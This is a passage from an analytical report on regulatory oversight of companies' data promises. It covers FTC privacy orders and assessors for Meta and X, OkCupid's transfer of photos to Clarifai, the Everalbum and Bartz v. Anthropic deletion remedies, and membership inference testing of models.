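The FTC used the same model for its 2022 order against Twitter. Critics, including privacy groups and members of both parties in Congress, objected that Facebook's settlement produced a "paper trail" without changing its business model. William Kovacic, a former FTC commissioner, had already told the Daily Herald in 2018 that the country had been trying to do privacy oversight "on the cheap."

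### What Protiviti found

Protiviti assessed the new programme's first six months, from October 2020 to April 2021. Its report was more than 230 pages long, compared with 54 for PwC's 2017 report. Protiviti concluded that the "key foundational elements" of an effective programme were in place, but that some were much less developed than others. The gaps and weaknesses showed that "substantial additional work is required", according to the FTC's *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order*.

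Facebook described the same report more favourably. In *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment*, Protti (2021), Facebook's chief privacy officer for product, quoted the passage about foundational elements but left out the one about substantial additional work. He wrote that the recommendations were what one would expect for an early-stage programme of this complexity, and that Facebook had already identified many of the same problems. In a letter to the FTC, Facebook (2021) said that it had given Protiviti "extensive access" to employees and documents, and that the board's committee had met the assessor four times in six months.

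Protiviti's report is some evidence that the new design detects more than the old one. Protiviti found problems in how Facebook managed outside companies' access to data. The FTC considered these problems especially significant because they involved "the same areas that precipitated the Commission's previous action". PwC had given favourable opinions on those areas in 2015 and 2017. Protiviti also found deficiencies in how Facebook assessed privacy risks and how it managed data over time.

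The comparison is imperfect, though. The new order requires the assessor to list gaps, and Facebook had just rebuilt its programme from scratch, so even a fairly lenient assessor would have had gaps to report. PwC's 2019 report also shows that an assessor working under the old order could find serious faults when it had reason to look. The new order has the advantage of requiring a critical examination every two years, even without a scandal.

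Outsiders can't judge how good that examination was. *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance* (Swift, 2021) describes the copy of the assessment that MLex obtained through a freedom-of-information request, which omits how many documents Protiviti reviewed and how many people it interviewed. Protiviti wrote that it tested whether outside apps could operate only within the limits Facebook set for them, which is the test that matters most after Cambridge Analytica, but the public cannot read how it did so. Meta (Facebook's name since October 2021) said that the FTC decided on the redactions with input from the company and Protiviti, and that the redactions protected confidential commercial information.

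The FTC's own documents are similarly opaque. Its preliminary findings describe the gaps in Facebook's programme in more than a thousand numbered paragraphs, most of which are blank in the public version. Even the number of gaps is missing from the agency's 2025 decision. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of weak controls could help people exploit them, but publishing the number of interviews seems unlikely to cause harm.

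In one visible fragment of testimony, a witness explained that it is hard to know "for sure that this data was never used in this feature" because one would have to check many little-used systems. A developer that promises never to train on certain data has to make a similar search to be sure it has kept its promise.

### The FTC's attempt to change the order again

In May 2023 the FTC ordered Meta to show cause why the agency should not tighten the 2020 order. One of the FTC's three charges, based mainly on Protiviti's report, was that Meta had failed to establish an effective privacy programme. The other two were that Meta had broken specific promises.

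Zuckerberg had made one of those promises in March 2018, during the Cambridge Analytica scandal. If someone had not used an app for three months, he wrote, "we will turn off the app's access to their information." Facebook launched the feature in April, but it did not always work. If Anna had stopped using an app but her friend Ben had not, the app could use Ben's login to request Anna's data, and Facebook's software did not check whether its access to her data had expired.

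A Facebook engineer noticed the error on June 16, 2020, more than two years after the launch, and Facebook notified the FTC on June 29. Users had little chance of finding it because the company's Privacy Checkup tool did not show them expired apps. An assessor could have found it with two test accounts that were friends, but might have missed it with only one account.

The other promise concerned Messenger Kids, a messaging app for children under 13. Facebook had said children could communicate only with contacts their parents approved, but coding errors let some of them join group chats and video calls with people their parents had not approved. Facebook had fixed these errors by July 2019, before Protiviti began work. The new system was not in place when these two failures began, and it did not find them, so they don't show how well it works.

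The FTC proposed to ban Meta from making money from the data of users under 18, including by using it to train algorithms or models. It also wanted to stop Meta from launching any new or modified product until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy programme had no material gaps. This would give the assessor much more power but also put it under much more pressure, since a company that Meta pays could hold up all of Meta's launches.

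A less prominent proposal would have addressed a gap in the 2020 order by requiring Meta to report when it violated its own commitments. The FTC's *Proposed Decision and Order* defines a commitment as any statement to consumers about how their data is handled, including statements in settings and blog posts, so Zuckerberg's post about unused apps would have counted. Gray had criticised Google's assessments for apparently considering only the company's official privacy policy.

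Meta called the action a "political stunt", according to JD Supra (2023). In April 2024 it filed an 847-page response to the FTC's factual findings, which it said were inaccurate or incomplete. At an oral argument that November, Meta's lawyer said the company "vigorously" disputed the allegations, according to a transcript published by the FTC (2024). He also argued that the FTC could not reopen the order even if the allegations were true.

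American Action Forum's *Biden FTC's Regulation Through Consent Decree* (2023) criticised the FTC's timing, because Protiviti's report was two years old and covered only the programme's first months, and the next assessment was due within a few months. It also argued that the proposed limits on children's data had little to do with the violations, and that Meta had largely or completely fixed its broken promises before the 2020 order. The criticism of the timing is fair, but Meta had not fixed everything before the order, because the error involving unused apps continued for several weeks after it took effect.

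Using a candid first report as grounds for harsher terms might also lead companies to cooperate less with their assessors or look for more lenient ones. The FTC's power to approve the assessor offers some protection against the latter.

Most of the litigation since 2023 has been about who may change the order. The FTC argues that the law lets it modify its own orders when circumstances change or the public interest requires it. Meta says only the federal court that approved the 2020 settlement can change it. Judge Timothy Kelly of that court rejected Meta's argument in November 2023, reasoning that he had ordered Meta to pay the penalty and consent to the new FTC order, but not to comply with that order's terms.

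In January 2025 the FTC ruled that it had the authority to modify consent orders, subject to the appeal over jurisdiction. Four months later, the appeals court reversed Kelly's decision. It found that a provision in the 2020 settlement gave him jurisdiction, according to MLex's *Meta's US constitutional challenge to reopening 2020 privacy settlement gets revived* (2025). The ruling let Meta bring its challenge but did not settle whether the FTC could change the order.

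Meta then renewed its motion to stop the FTC. MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026) reports that the government opposed the motion in April 2026, arguing that Meta knew when it negotiated the settlement that the law let the FTC modify its own orders. In November 2026 Meta's lawyer was still telling the judge that his court had exclusive jurisdiction, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*. The court appears not to have ruled by early December, more than five years after Protiviti submitted its report.

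A New Mexico state judge has moved faster, ordering Meta to pay $25 billion for lying about its data privacy practices, including after Cambridge Analytica, according to Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*. The amount is five times the FTC's 2019 penalty.

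## Twitter and X: changing assessors and asking to end oversight

Twitter, now called X, came under an FTC order in March 2011, seven months before Google did. Hackers had broken into its internal systems. They could read posts that users had marked private and send fake ones from any account, including those of then President-elect Barack Obama and Fox News, according to the California Business & Consumer Services Agency. The FTC charged Twitter with failing to take reasonable security measures and with misrepresenting the ones it had, but Twitter paid no penalty.

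The order barred Twitter for 20 years from misleading people about how it protected their private information. It also required a security programme, with outside assessments every other year for ten years, according to an FTC press release quoted in Southwest Ledger's *X Corp. wants FTC to set aside settlement order with Twitter*.

### Phone numbers given for security

Many people gave Twitter a phone number or email address to log in more securely or recover a lost password. Advertisers could upload lists of their customers' contact details, and Twitter would show their ads to the matching accounts. In October 2019, Twitter disclosed that it might have used the security details for this matching too, and said this was unintentional. Advertisers never received these details.

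The government later said the practice lasted from at least May 2013 to at least September 2019. It affected more than 140 million users, according to a comment that Check My Ads (2026) and 14 other advocacy groups submitted to the FTC.

The ten years of assessments covered this whole period. But X Corp.'s *Petition to Reopen and Set Aside* (2026), the company's request to end FTC oversight, credits Twitter with finding the problem and mentions no assessor who had warned of it. This may be because the assessors had to examine a security programme, and the obvious way to do that is to check whether intruders can reach people's data. An assessor could have confirmed that the phone numbers were safe from hackers and still not have learned that Twitter used them to sell advertising.

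The ban on misleading users did cover the practice. In May 2022 Twitter agreed to pay $150 million, just over $1 per affected user, and accepted a new order lasting until 2042.

X now disputes that Twitter deceived anyone. In January 2026 a California appeals court ruled against users who had sued over the same conduct, because Twitter had disclosed both the security and the marketing uses in its privacy policy. The California Supreme Court has agreed to review the case, but only on who may sue. The 15 groups reply that, under the FTC Act, deception depends on what a reasonable person would have understood when Twitter requested the number.

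An assessor would also have to choose what to compare the advertising system with. They might have found no conflict with the privacy policy, but they probably would have found one with the screen where people entered their phone numbers.

### Zatko's disclosure

In July 2022, soon after the settlement, Twitter's former head of security, Peiter Zatko, sent a disclosure to the FTC and other federal agencies alleging that the company's security was far worse than its regulators knew. Zatko, a well-known hacker, had led security at Twitter from late 2020 until the company dismissed him in January 2022. CNN and the Washington Post reported on the disclosure in August.

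Zatko alleged that about half of Twitter's employees had access to sensitive live systems, that many of its servers ran outdated software, and that the company had never complied with the 2011 order. He also alleged that Twitter did not reliably delete the data of people who closed their accounts, and that it had misled regulators about this.

Twitter responded that it had fired Zatko for poor performance and that his account was inaccurate and lacked context. It defended its record of complying with the FTC to CNN by citing the outside assessments it had filed under the 2011 order.

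Those assessments were a weak defence, because Twitter had just paid $150 million for a violation that took place while assessors were checking its programme. Zatko's disclosure isn't conclusive either, because he had lost his job and had his own reasons to criticise the company. But he had run the department responsible for limiting access to live systems, so he was better placed than an assessor to know how many people had it. In September 2022 he told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the FTC was letting companies grade their own homework.

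### The 2022 order's tools

The FTC modelled the new order on the one it had issued to Facebook in 2020. The company proposes an assessor, and the FTC's associate director for enforcement can approve or reject the choice in their "sole discretion". The first assessment covers one year, and each later one covers two.

The assessor must judge how well the company carries out each of the nine elements of its privacy and security programme. As under Facebook's order, it must list gaps and weaknesses and can't rely primarily on management's assertions. It must also give the status of gaps from earlier reports, identify the documents, samples and interviews it relied on, and explain why they were sufficient. It can't cite trade secrets or legal privilege to keep documents from the FTC.

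Other terms deal more directly with the misuse of phone numbers. Before launching any product or practice that poses a material risk to people's private information, the company must write down the context in which it will collect the information, such as a security setting or a prompt offering better ads. It must also record any limits on use that follow from that context and from what it told people. A new use of existing data counts as a new practice, so connecting security phone numbers to the advertising system would now require a written review stating why people had supplied them.

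X must also keep copies of its widely distributed statements about privacy, along with the material it relied on to make them. These records are close to the inventory of promises that Gray found missing at Google. The order requires the assessor to evaluate the programme, but not to check each of those statements against what X does.

FTC staff can demand sworn answers, documents and depositions within 14 days, without a court's permission. They can also pose as ordinary users. These powers make the FTC less dependent on the assessor, which is useful because only the first assessment goes to the agency automatically. X keeps the later ones and must hand them over within ten days if the FTC asks.

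### Ernst & Young's resignation

Elon Musk completed his purchase of Twitter on October 27, 2022. Within about two weeks, the company's heads of privacy, information security and compliance had resigned. EY, the company's assessor, resigned in early 2023. The FTC approved FTI Consulting to replace EY, and FTI carried out the first assessment under the new order.

In July 2023 X asked a federal court in California for relief from the order. It argued in part that FTC staff had tried to influence EY. David Roque of EY had testified that staff seemed to be trying to shape the assessment's result before EY had begun work. He said staff had conveyed that they expected EY to find deficiencies and had given it a list of the kinds of procedures they wanted. He also said that if the report lacked certain findings, EY "should expect the FTC would follow up very significantly".

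Some of what Roque described is reasonable supervision. Gray had recommended that the FTC tell assessors in advance what to cover, and the agency had little reason to expect a flawless programme after the resignations. Roque confirmed in the same deposition that the entire internal audit team had left, along with the compliance functions. But if Roque's account is accurate, FTC staff went too far by telling the assessor what to find as well as what to test, because fear of the regulator compromises an assessor's independence as much as fear of the client does.

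X chose which passages of the testimony to quote and does not explain in its petition why EY resigned. The excerpts support a complaint about how staff behaved, but they don't show that EY changed any conclusion.

Law360's *FTC Fights X Corp.'s 'Drastic' Bid To End Privacy Settlement* reports that the FTC opposed the request. Judge Thomas Hixson denied it in November 2023. He essentially held that he had no authority to change an FTC order, according to MediaPost's *Judge Refuses To Scrap X Corp. Deal With FTC Over Ad-Targeting Snafu*. He therefore did not have to decide whether FTC staff had pressed EY towards a result.

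X also objected to the FTC's demand letters, especially one from December 2022. Musk had invited journalists to look through internal messages for the Twitter Files, a series of articles about how the company had moderated content. In the letter, FTC staff named four of the journalists and asked X to identify everyone in the media who had received access, and to say who had approved it and why. X considers this an attempt to intimidate it over protected speech.

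Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, told Congress that the agency was investigating whether the company had exposed users' private messages. She wrote in February 2024 that Musk had directed employees to "take actions that would have violated the FTC's Order", and that longtime security staff had intervened and added safeguards.

Asking which outsiders could see private messages clearly falls within a privacy order. The FTC had less obvious reason to ask what the access was for, although a reviewer would normally want to know why someone needed private data. According to Khan, the agency's own investigation uncovered the risk while X was between assessors.

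### X's case for release

On May 15, 2026, X asked the FTC to set the order aside or, failing that, to end it by December 31. The request relies on the same legal power the FTC has been trying to use to tighten Meta's order.

X's central evidence is FTI's assessment of the two years to May 2025. According to X, FTI reviewed documents, interviewed staff, tested samples across all the controls, and found no material noncompliance. X quotes FTI's conclusion that X "implemented and maintained the Program required by Provision V of the Order". X asked the FTC to keep the whole report confidential. In the public copy of the petition, even the names of the standards behind X's programme are blacked out.

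X also says it has committed no violation "or near violation" of the order, which contradicts Khan's letter.

X says the costs have come to nearly $17 million since 2022. In a sworn declaration, its head of privacy, Joshua Harris, attributed about $15.6 million to lawyers and auditors and about $1 million to 13,000 hours of staff time. He did not separate the auditors' fees from the lawyers', so the cost of the assessments alone is unclear.

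X is less consistent about the FTC's demands. In one place it says it has answered more than 200 demand letters and produced more than 22,000 documents since Musk's purchase. In another it gives the same totals for the period up to mid-2023, but describes the 200 as demands for information, sent in about one letter every two weeks. At that rate X would have received fewer than 30 letters in the order's first year. The 200 are therefore probably individual requests, since one letter alone contained 27. If the document total is right for both dates, X produced few or no documents after mid-2023, and most of this burden ended long ago.

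X also argues that Twitter in effect no longer exists, because the people responsible for the misuse have left and new staff have built a new programme. It adds that a future FTC could use the order to punish X for the opinions it hosts, and that the order slows American progress in AI.

X describes itself as central to a group of companies that includes xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot. It argues that assessments and privacy reviews take up time its engineers could spend building AI, and warns that a hostile FTC could use the order as leverage over the entire group. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the FTC to review its orders and seek to change any that "unduly burden AI innovation". The agency has since set aside an order against Rytr, an AI writing service.

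Harris's figures make the argument about engineers hard to accept. 13,000 hours over four years is equivalent to fewer than two full-time employees, and engineers would not have worked all of those hours.

The order also restricts AI training less than either side implies. The 15 groups point out that X trained its models on hundreds of millions of posts without meaningful consent, and they argue that its demand for data calls for more oversight. But the order does not cover information that users intend to make public, so X is largely free to train on public posts. The order would apply if X wanted to train on private messages or phone numbers.

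### Objections and support

In a July letter published by the Office of Senator Markey (2026), Senators Edward Markey, Richard Blumenthal and Ron Wyden urged the FTC to refuse. They put the cost at about $4.25 million a year, a small sum for a company Musk bought for $44 billion, and wrote that he "knew what he was buying". Musk signed the purchase agreement a month before the FTC issued the 2022 order, but completed the deal five months after the order.

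The senators also objected that if a merger or new name could end an order, any company could escape that way. The order binds Twitter's "successors and assigns", which supports their objection. X cites a 1995 decision in which the FTC released the companies that had taken over the publisher of DC Comics from an order. The 15 groups point out that this order was 35 years old and that the FTC ended it under a policy of retiring old competition orders.

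The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group and one of the 15, added that AI creates new risks for data people gave for another purpose, because users can sometimes prompt a model to output data it was trained on. California's agency noted that X had not proposed a cheaper way to prove that it was protecting people's data.

The opponents' evidence about X's current security is weaker. Both the 15 groups and California's agency cite reports from April 2025 that data on 200 million X users was circulating online. The reports date from the period FTI assessed, but neither comment shows when the data left X or whether a failure in the current programme was responsible.

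X has substantial support too. Iowa led a coalition of 13 state attorneys general who backed the petition, according to MediaPost's *Musk Petition To Scrap FTC Order Draws Mixed Responses*. They argued that the FTC had "weaponized" the order against speech. MLex's *Public comments on X petition over US FTC privacy order* (2026) reports that William Barr, a former US attorney general, made the same complaint in one of nearly 80 public comments.

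Other supporters were more concerned with the length of FTC orders in general. *Rethinking FTC Order Duration* (Villafranco, 2026) summarises a comment by Villafranco's law firm, Kelley Drye, which proposed a default limit of ten years, with shorter terms for some duties. The firm argued that long orders can lock companies into outdated methods and keep imposing costs after the companies have shown they comply.

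The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2026), a group that advocates limited government, wants most orders to end within five years. It cites a 2017 report from the American Bar Association's antitrust section, but that report made an exception for fraud and repeat offences, and Twitter had already broken one order. The foundation also objects that X cannot ask a court to limit the 14-day demands, as a party to a lawsuit could. This criticism is reasonable, and the FTC could fix the problem without ending the order.

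X's May 2022 order would still apply in 2026 under either proposed limit. It would last until May 2027 under a five-year limit and until 2032 under a ten-year limit. A five-year limit would have ended Twitter's first order in March 2016, more than three years before the company stopped using details collected for account security to target advertising. The FTC would have had no order to enforce for about half of the period of misuse.

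The case for shortening the assessments is stronger than the case for shortening the ban on deception, because assessments cost money every year, while a ban on misleading users places little burden on an honest company. The 2011 order already treated the two differently, imposing assessments for ten years and the ban for 20. The 2022 order imposes both for 20 years.

### A decision that is overdue

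The FTC took comments on the petition until July 2 and said it would then vote (FTC, 2026). The law gives the agency 120 days from filing to decide on such a request, and that period ended on September 12. The agency appears not to have decided by early December.

The FTC recently released Rytr, but in December 2025 it refused to release the company behind the SpyFone app. It wrote that changes a company could have foreseen when it settled are not sufficient grounds for release, and it rejected the complaint that the terms cost too much. X's compliance costs were at least as foreseeable as those in the SpyFone case.

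Politics could affect the outcome. The Supreme Court ruled this year that FTC members no longer serve independently of the president, according to Law360's *The End Of An 'Independent' FTC*. California's agency warned that granting the petition would raise "the appearance of political favoritism toward Elon Musk". X fears that a future administration will use the order against it. Both sides describe oversight that depends on who controls the FTC, though they disagree about who is abusing its power.

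### Two readings of a clean report

X treats FTI's findings as proof that the order has achieved its purpose and can end. The 15 groups argue that X built its programme because the order required one, so a good result is a reason to keep the order. One would expect a favourable assessment whichever side is right. To decide between them, the FTC would need to know how X would behave without the order.

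X argues that it would keep its programme because European, Californian and other privacy laws require much of the same work. That is partly true. European law, for example, also requires companies to assess some privacy risks before they introduce a new service. But Ireland's data protection regulator opened an inquiry in April 2025 into X's use of Europeans' data to train Grok, so X's compliance with those laws is in question. Those laws also don't entitle the FTC to an assessor's report, or to sworn answers within 14 days.

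The episode with the journalists is the best available evidence of how X might behave. If Khan's account is right, Musk gave instructions that would have violated the order, and employees prevented the violation. They might have done the same without an order, but it gave them a strong reason to refuse. Some of the people who knew the rules best had already left. The episode favours the 15 groups' reading, though it took place within weeks of the takeover and X may have improved since.

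Both readings also assume that FTI's report is reliable. PwC had given Facebook three favourable reports before its critical one in 2019. The 2022 order requires much more of an assessor than Facebook's first order did, which makes FTI's opinion more credible, but the public can't see what FTI tested. The order also required FTI to list gaps and weaknesses, and X does not say in the public petition whether FTI found any. When Facebook announced the results of its 2021 assessment, it left out the assessor's conclusion that substantial work remained.

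As part of its case, X says it has "structurally eliminated" the mixing of security details with advertising, but it blacked out the passage that leads up to this claim. Testers could still check the claim directly. They could open accounts and give X new phone numbers solely for login security, then upload those numbers as an advertiser's customer list and see whether ads aimed at that list reached the accounts. FTC staff could run this test, since the order lets them pose as users.

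X has asked only for the whole order to end, but the FTC could also relax it in stages. The agency could keep the ban on deception and require assessments less often after each good report, then restore the original schedule if X's programme deteriorated.

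## OkCupid and Clarifai: training on data that users were promised would not be shared

In September 2014, the dating service OkCupid gave nearly three million of its users' photos to Clarifai, an AI company that develops facial-recognition software. OkCupid was under no FTC order and had no outside assessor at the time. Clarifai's founder, Matthew Zeiler, had emailed an OkCupid co-founder to say that the site "must have a HUGE amount of awesome data for this", according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026).

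OkCupid promised in its privacy policy to share personal information only with service providers, business partners and companies in its corporate family, or where the law required it, or after telling users and letting them opt out. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* alleges that Clarifai fitted none of these categories. Clarifai didn't pay for the photos or do any work for OkCupid, but OkCupid's founders had invested in it. OkCupid also gave Clarifai demographic and location data, signed no formal agreement and set no limits on how Clarifai could use the photos or data.

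The promise was fairly precise, though "business partners" was open to interpretation. The policy might have allowed the same transfer if a signed agreement had made Clarifai a partner. OkCupid and its owner, Match, settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court has decided what the phrase covers.

### Eleven and a half years from transfer to settlement

OkCupid's users had no way of seeing the transfer. What the public knows about it came out in stages:

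| What became known | What revealed it | Time since the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifai had obtained OkCupid photos | A New York Times article in 2019 | About 5 years |
| Match was allegedly withholding nearly all its relevant internal messages from the FTC | The FTC's request to a court in May 2022 | Over 7½ years |
| OkCupid had no contract with Clarifai, and its president and chief technology officer had helped with the transfer | The FTC's complaint in March 2026 | 11½ years |
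| Clarifai said it had deleted the photos and the models trained on them | Clarifai's statements to the FTC and a congresswoman's office in April 2026 | Over 11½ years |

The FTC alleges that executives at Match and OkCupid prepared a statement for the Times that obscured what had happened. OkCupid told users who asked that "any implication that OkCupid released users' information" to Clarifai was false.

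The FTC opened its investigation after the article and formally demanded documents from Match in March 2020. Match withheld most of its internal messages by claiming legal privilege, which the FTC considered improper, according to the National Law Review (2022). The FTC went to court two years after making the demand. Match asked to investigate the agency's motives and to keep the proceedings secret, but a magistrate judge refused both requests, as Mealey's reported in *Match Group's Discovery, Seal Motions Denied In FTC Enforcement Action* (2023). The FTC eventually won and announced the settlement on March 30, 2026, almost seven years after the article.

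A private lawsuit against Clarifai had ended much sooner. The plaintiff sued in Illinois, which has a strict law on biometric data, but a federal court there dismissed the case in 2021 because Clarifai did too little business in the state. The National Law Review reports that the company had sold to two Illinois customers, for a total of seven cents.

### What the order requires

The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) lasts 20 years from the day a judge enters it. Its main term forbids the companies to misrepresent what personal information they collect, share or delete, why they do so, and what their privacy settings do. This applies only to OkCupid and any dating service that succeeds it, although Match runs about 45 dating platforms. The other duties mostly concern reports and records:

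- After one year, each company must send the FTC a sworn report on how it is complying.
- For ten years, the companies must give the order to their directors and to the managers responsible for privacy statements, and must report changes in corporate structure.
- For the same ten years, they must create records of OkCupid's revenue, privacy complaints and compliance, and keep each record for five years.
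- FTC staff can demand further sworn reports, documents and depositions on 14 days' notice, and can pose as customers.

The order imposes no fine, because the FTC can't seek civil penalties for a first violation of this kind. It also doesn't require an outside assessor, a privacy programme, notice to the people in the photos or the deletion of anything. The lack of an earlier order doesn't explain why these requirements are missing, because the FTC had no earlier order against Google in 2011 or Facebook in 2012 and still required both companies to have privacy programmes and 20 years of outside assessments.

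The OkCupid order differs even more from the later orders against Facebook and Twitter, which required pre-launch privacy reviews and FTC-approved assessors. Under the OkCupid order, the FTC will rely on one scheduled report written by the companies themselves, plus whatever else it thinks to request.

An assessor might still have missed the transfer to Clarifai. PwC had checked Google's contracts with outside firms for privacy clauses, but OkCupid had no contract with Clarifai to check. Two of the executives an assessor would normally interview had helped with the transfer. An assessor would have needed technical records of large exports of user photos to find it, and would have had to ask where each export went.

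The most useful part of the order is probably the FTC's power to demand documents and testimony without first asking a judge, which might have saved years in the original investigation. Match could still argue that legal privilege protects its messages. Because a court issued the order, not the FTC, a violation would be contempt of court. As Gray pointed out in discussing LifeLock, contempt requires stronger evidence than a breach of an FTC order does.

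### What it would take to confirm Clarifai's deletion

The FTC did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing. The case was about a broken promise to OkCupid's users, and Clarifai had made them no promise. The order therefore did not bind Clarifai, which had the photos and the models.

Clarifai certified to the FTC on April 7, 2026 that it had deleted the OkCupid data, according to Reuters, which saw the document. On April 16 it told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, that it had also deleted any models trained on the data and that no third party had received the data from it. Reuters attributes the claim about models to the second statement, so the certification may have covered only the data. Clarifai did not answer questions about how many models it had deleted or how long they had been in use.

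To confirm all this, an outsider could start with the photos. Over 11 years Clarifai could have copied them to engineers' computers, cloud storage and backups. The outsider would need a list of every place the files had been, access to search those places, and a way to recognise an OkCupid photo. If OkCupid still has a record of what it sent, it could compute a digital fingerprint of each photo, which is a short code that is the same for identical files. The outsider could then search for those codes. Cropping or resizing a photo changes its fingerprint, so the outsider would also need software that can match altered copies.

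Clarifai might also have kept face embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed from a photo of someone's face. Software can use them to recognise the person even after the photo is deleted.

Confirming that no affected model survives is harder. Developers often make a new model by training an old one further. Suppose Clarifai had trained a model on OkCupid photos in 2015, used it as the starting point for another in 2018, and deleted only the first. The 2018 model would never have processed OkCupid photos, but it would retain some of what the first model learned from them. Clarifai could honestly believe that the 2018 model was not "trained on the data", but many of OkCupid's users would disagree. A checker would need training records that list each model's data and the earlier models it was built from, going back to 2014.

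Clarifai's customers may also hold copies. Clarifai said that it had not shared the data, but it could still have supplied customers with models trained on it. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* points out that nobody outside the company knows whether those models survive through licences to other companies or in derived models. A checker would need Clarifai's sales and licensing records, then confirmation of deletion from each customer that had received a copy.

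Deleting a model also destroys evidence of what it was trained on. Statistical tests can sometimes detect whether a model learned from particular data, but only while the model exists. An outside checker is therefore more useful before the deletion than afterwards. They could identify the affected models, test the ones the company says are unaffected, and then watch the company delete the affected ones.

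### Everalbum's sworn statements

The FTC had gone further in 2021 with Everalbum, which made the photo-storage app Ever. According to the FTC, Everalbum told users it would not apply facial recognition to their photos unless they turned it on. It then turned the feature on, with no way to turn it off, for everyone except people in three US states and the European Union. It also promised to delete the photos and videos of people who deactivated their accounts, but kept them.

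The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave Everalbum 30 days to delete those photos and videos. The company had 90 days to delete face embeddings it had made without users' consent, along with "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part" using biometric information from the app's users. Because the order says "in part", a company can't keep a model on the grounds that most of its training data came from elsewhere. It is less clear whether the wording covers a later model that merely started from an affected one.

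As proof of each deletion, the FTC required a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury. If Everalbum was legally required to keep something, for instance as evidence in a lawsuit, it had to describe what it was keeping and why. It then had to swear to the deletion within 30 days after that requirement ended. The FTC could also demand records and interview employees who agreed to talk. But the order did not require anyone outside the company to inspect its storage or training records.

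A sworn statement is better than an ordinary letter because lying under oath is a crime. But swearing to a statement does little to prevent honest mistakes, such as overlooking a backup or one of the little-used systems that the witness in the Facebook case described.

The public was also supposed to learn more about Everalbum's deletion than about Clarifai's. The World Privacy Forum's *FTC agrees to make compliance report public in face recognition-related case* quotes the FTC's May 2021 commitment, made at the group's request, to publish Everalbum's compliance report with trade secrets removed. Outsiders know about Clarifai's certification mainly because Reuters saw a copy.

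### Bartz v. Anthropic

A private lawsuit exposed the source of another AI developer's data. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued Anthropic for copyright infringement, not for breaking a promise, after it downloaded books from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. During discovery, each side in a lawsuit can make the other hand over evidence. The *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, refers to discovery that "uncovered the full scope of the misconduct alleged".

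The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) treats August 10, 2022 as the date of the downloads. The parties settled about three years later, and the court gave final approval in July 2026, much faster than in the OkCupid case. The authors who sued had a strong incentive to do so, since the law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work, and they didn't have to wait for a regulator to act.

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of some 482,000 books before costs and fees. It must also destroy the files it downloaded from the two libraries and any copies made from them, according to *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025), published by Lieff Cabraser, one of the authors' law firms. Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* adds that Anthropic must do this within 30 days of final judgment and must certify it in writing.

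This certification would be easier to check than Clarifai's because the settlement lists every book it covers, with titles, authors and registration numbers. A checker could search Anthropic's systems for those books, but the search would not be conclusive because the authors' claims also concerned books that Anthropic had scanned. A listed title might come from a scan, so the checker would have to trace the file's source. If the authors find evidence that Anthropic kept pirated files, they can return to the court, which retained the power to enforce the settlement.

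The settlement does not require Anthropic to delete any models. One objector asked for this, but the court ruled that it went beyond the scope of the settlement. The court instead cited Anthropic's statement that neither library, nor any part of one, was in the training data of "any of its commercially released large language models". The authors' lawyers had extensive discovery and may have seen evidence for this, but the court's order doesn't describe any. The statement doesn't cover models that Anthropic never released commercially, such as those it used only for research.

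### The FTC's position in 2026

The FTC still treats a broken data promise as deception. Christopher Mufarrige, the head of its consumer protection bureau, said in announcing the OkCupid settlement that the agency "enforces the privacy promises that companies make" (FTC press release). According to Venable, this was the agency's first privacy case under Section 5 since Andrew Ferguson became chair.

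The agency has become more reluctant to order deletion. On the day of the settlement, commissioner Mark Meador told a conference that deleting data and algorithms was among "the more extreme measures" (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*). He said that all options remained open but that "the remedy needs to actually solve the problem". The OkCupid order does poorly by that standard because it left the photos at Clarifai. The FTC could at least have required OkCupid to ask Clarifai to delete them and to report Clarifai's answer.

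The FTC often required deletion under Lina Khan, and Hughes and Whitford associate the remedy with her time as chair. But the agency had already proposed the Everalbum order under Joe Simons, who was chair during the first Trump administration, so deletion did not begin as one party's policy.

Meador also said that the FTC would issue guidance on data privacy, and that its work on AI was mainly about deception in scams. Neither his reported remarks nor the OkCupid settlement withdrew the staff post of January 2024, which warned AI developers not to train on customers' data after promising not to. The post was never binding, but its main legal argument is the one the FTC used against OkCupid. The post also reminded developers that the FTC had made companies delete their models, but that threat is now weaker. A developer that secretly trained on its customers' files could still face a deception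 case, but if it had no earlier order against it, a settlement on OkCupid's terms would let it keep the model and pay no fine.

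## Testing a model for data it was promised not to contain

Journalists exposed the transfer of OkCupid's photos, and a lawsuit established where Anthropic obtained pirated books. A customer who suspects a developer of training on their files could also look for evidence in the model itself. The developer does not hire the tester, write the criteria or redact the result.

The usual method is membership inference, a statistical test of whether a given item was in a model's training data. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016), Shokri, Stronati and colleagues set out the problem of deciding this from a model's outputs alone. They tested models that sort data into categories, including some built with Google's and Amazon's commercial services. Later researchers applied the idea to language models.

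### The test and its errors

The null hypothesis is that the developer did not train the model on the text. Testing this requires a score that tends to differ between texts the developer trained on and texts it did not.

A common score is the model's *loss* on the text. At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The loss is the average of −log(probability) over the tokens that actually come next. It is 2.30 if the model gives each of those tokens a probability of 10%, and 0.69 if it gives each of them 50%. Training on a text lowers the model's loss on it, so the tester rejects the null hypothesis if the loss is below a chosen threshold.

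Two rates describe how good the test is. The true positive rate is the share of texts used in training that the test flags, and the false positive rate is the share of unused texts that it flags. A looser threshold for flagging a text raises both rates.

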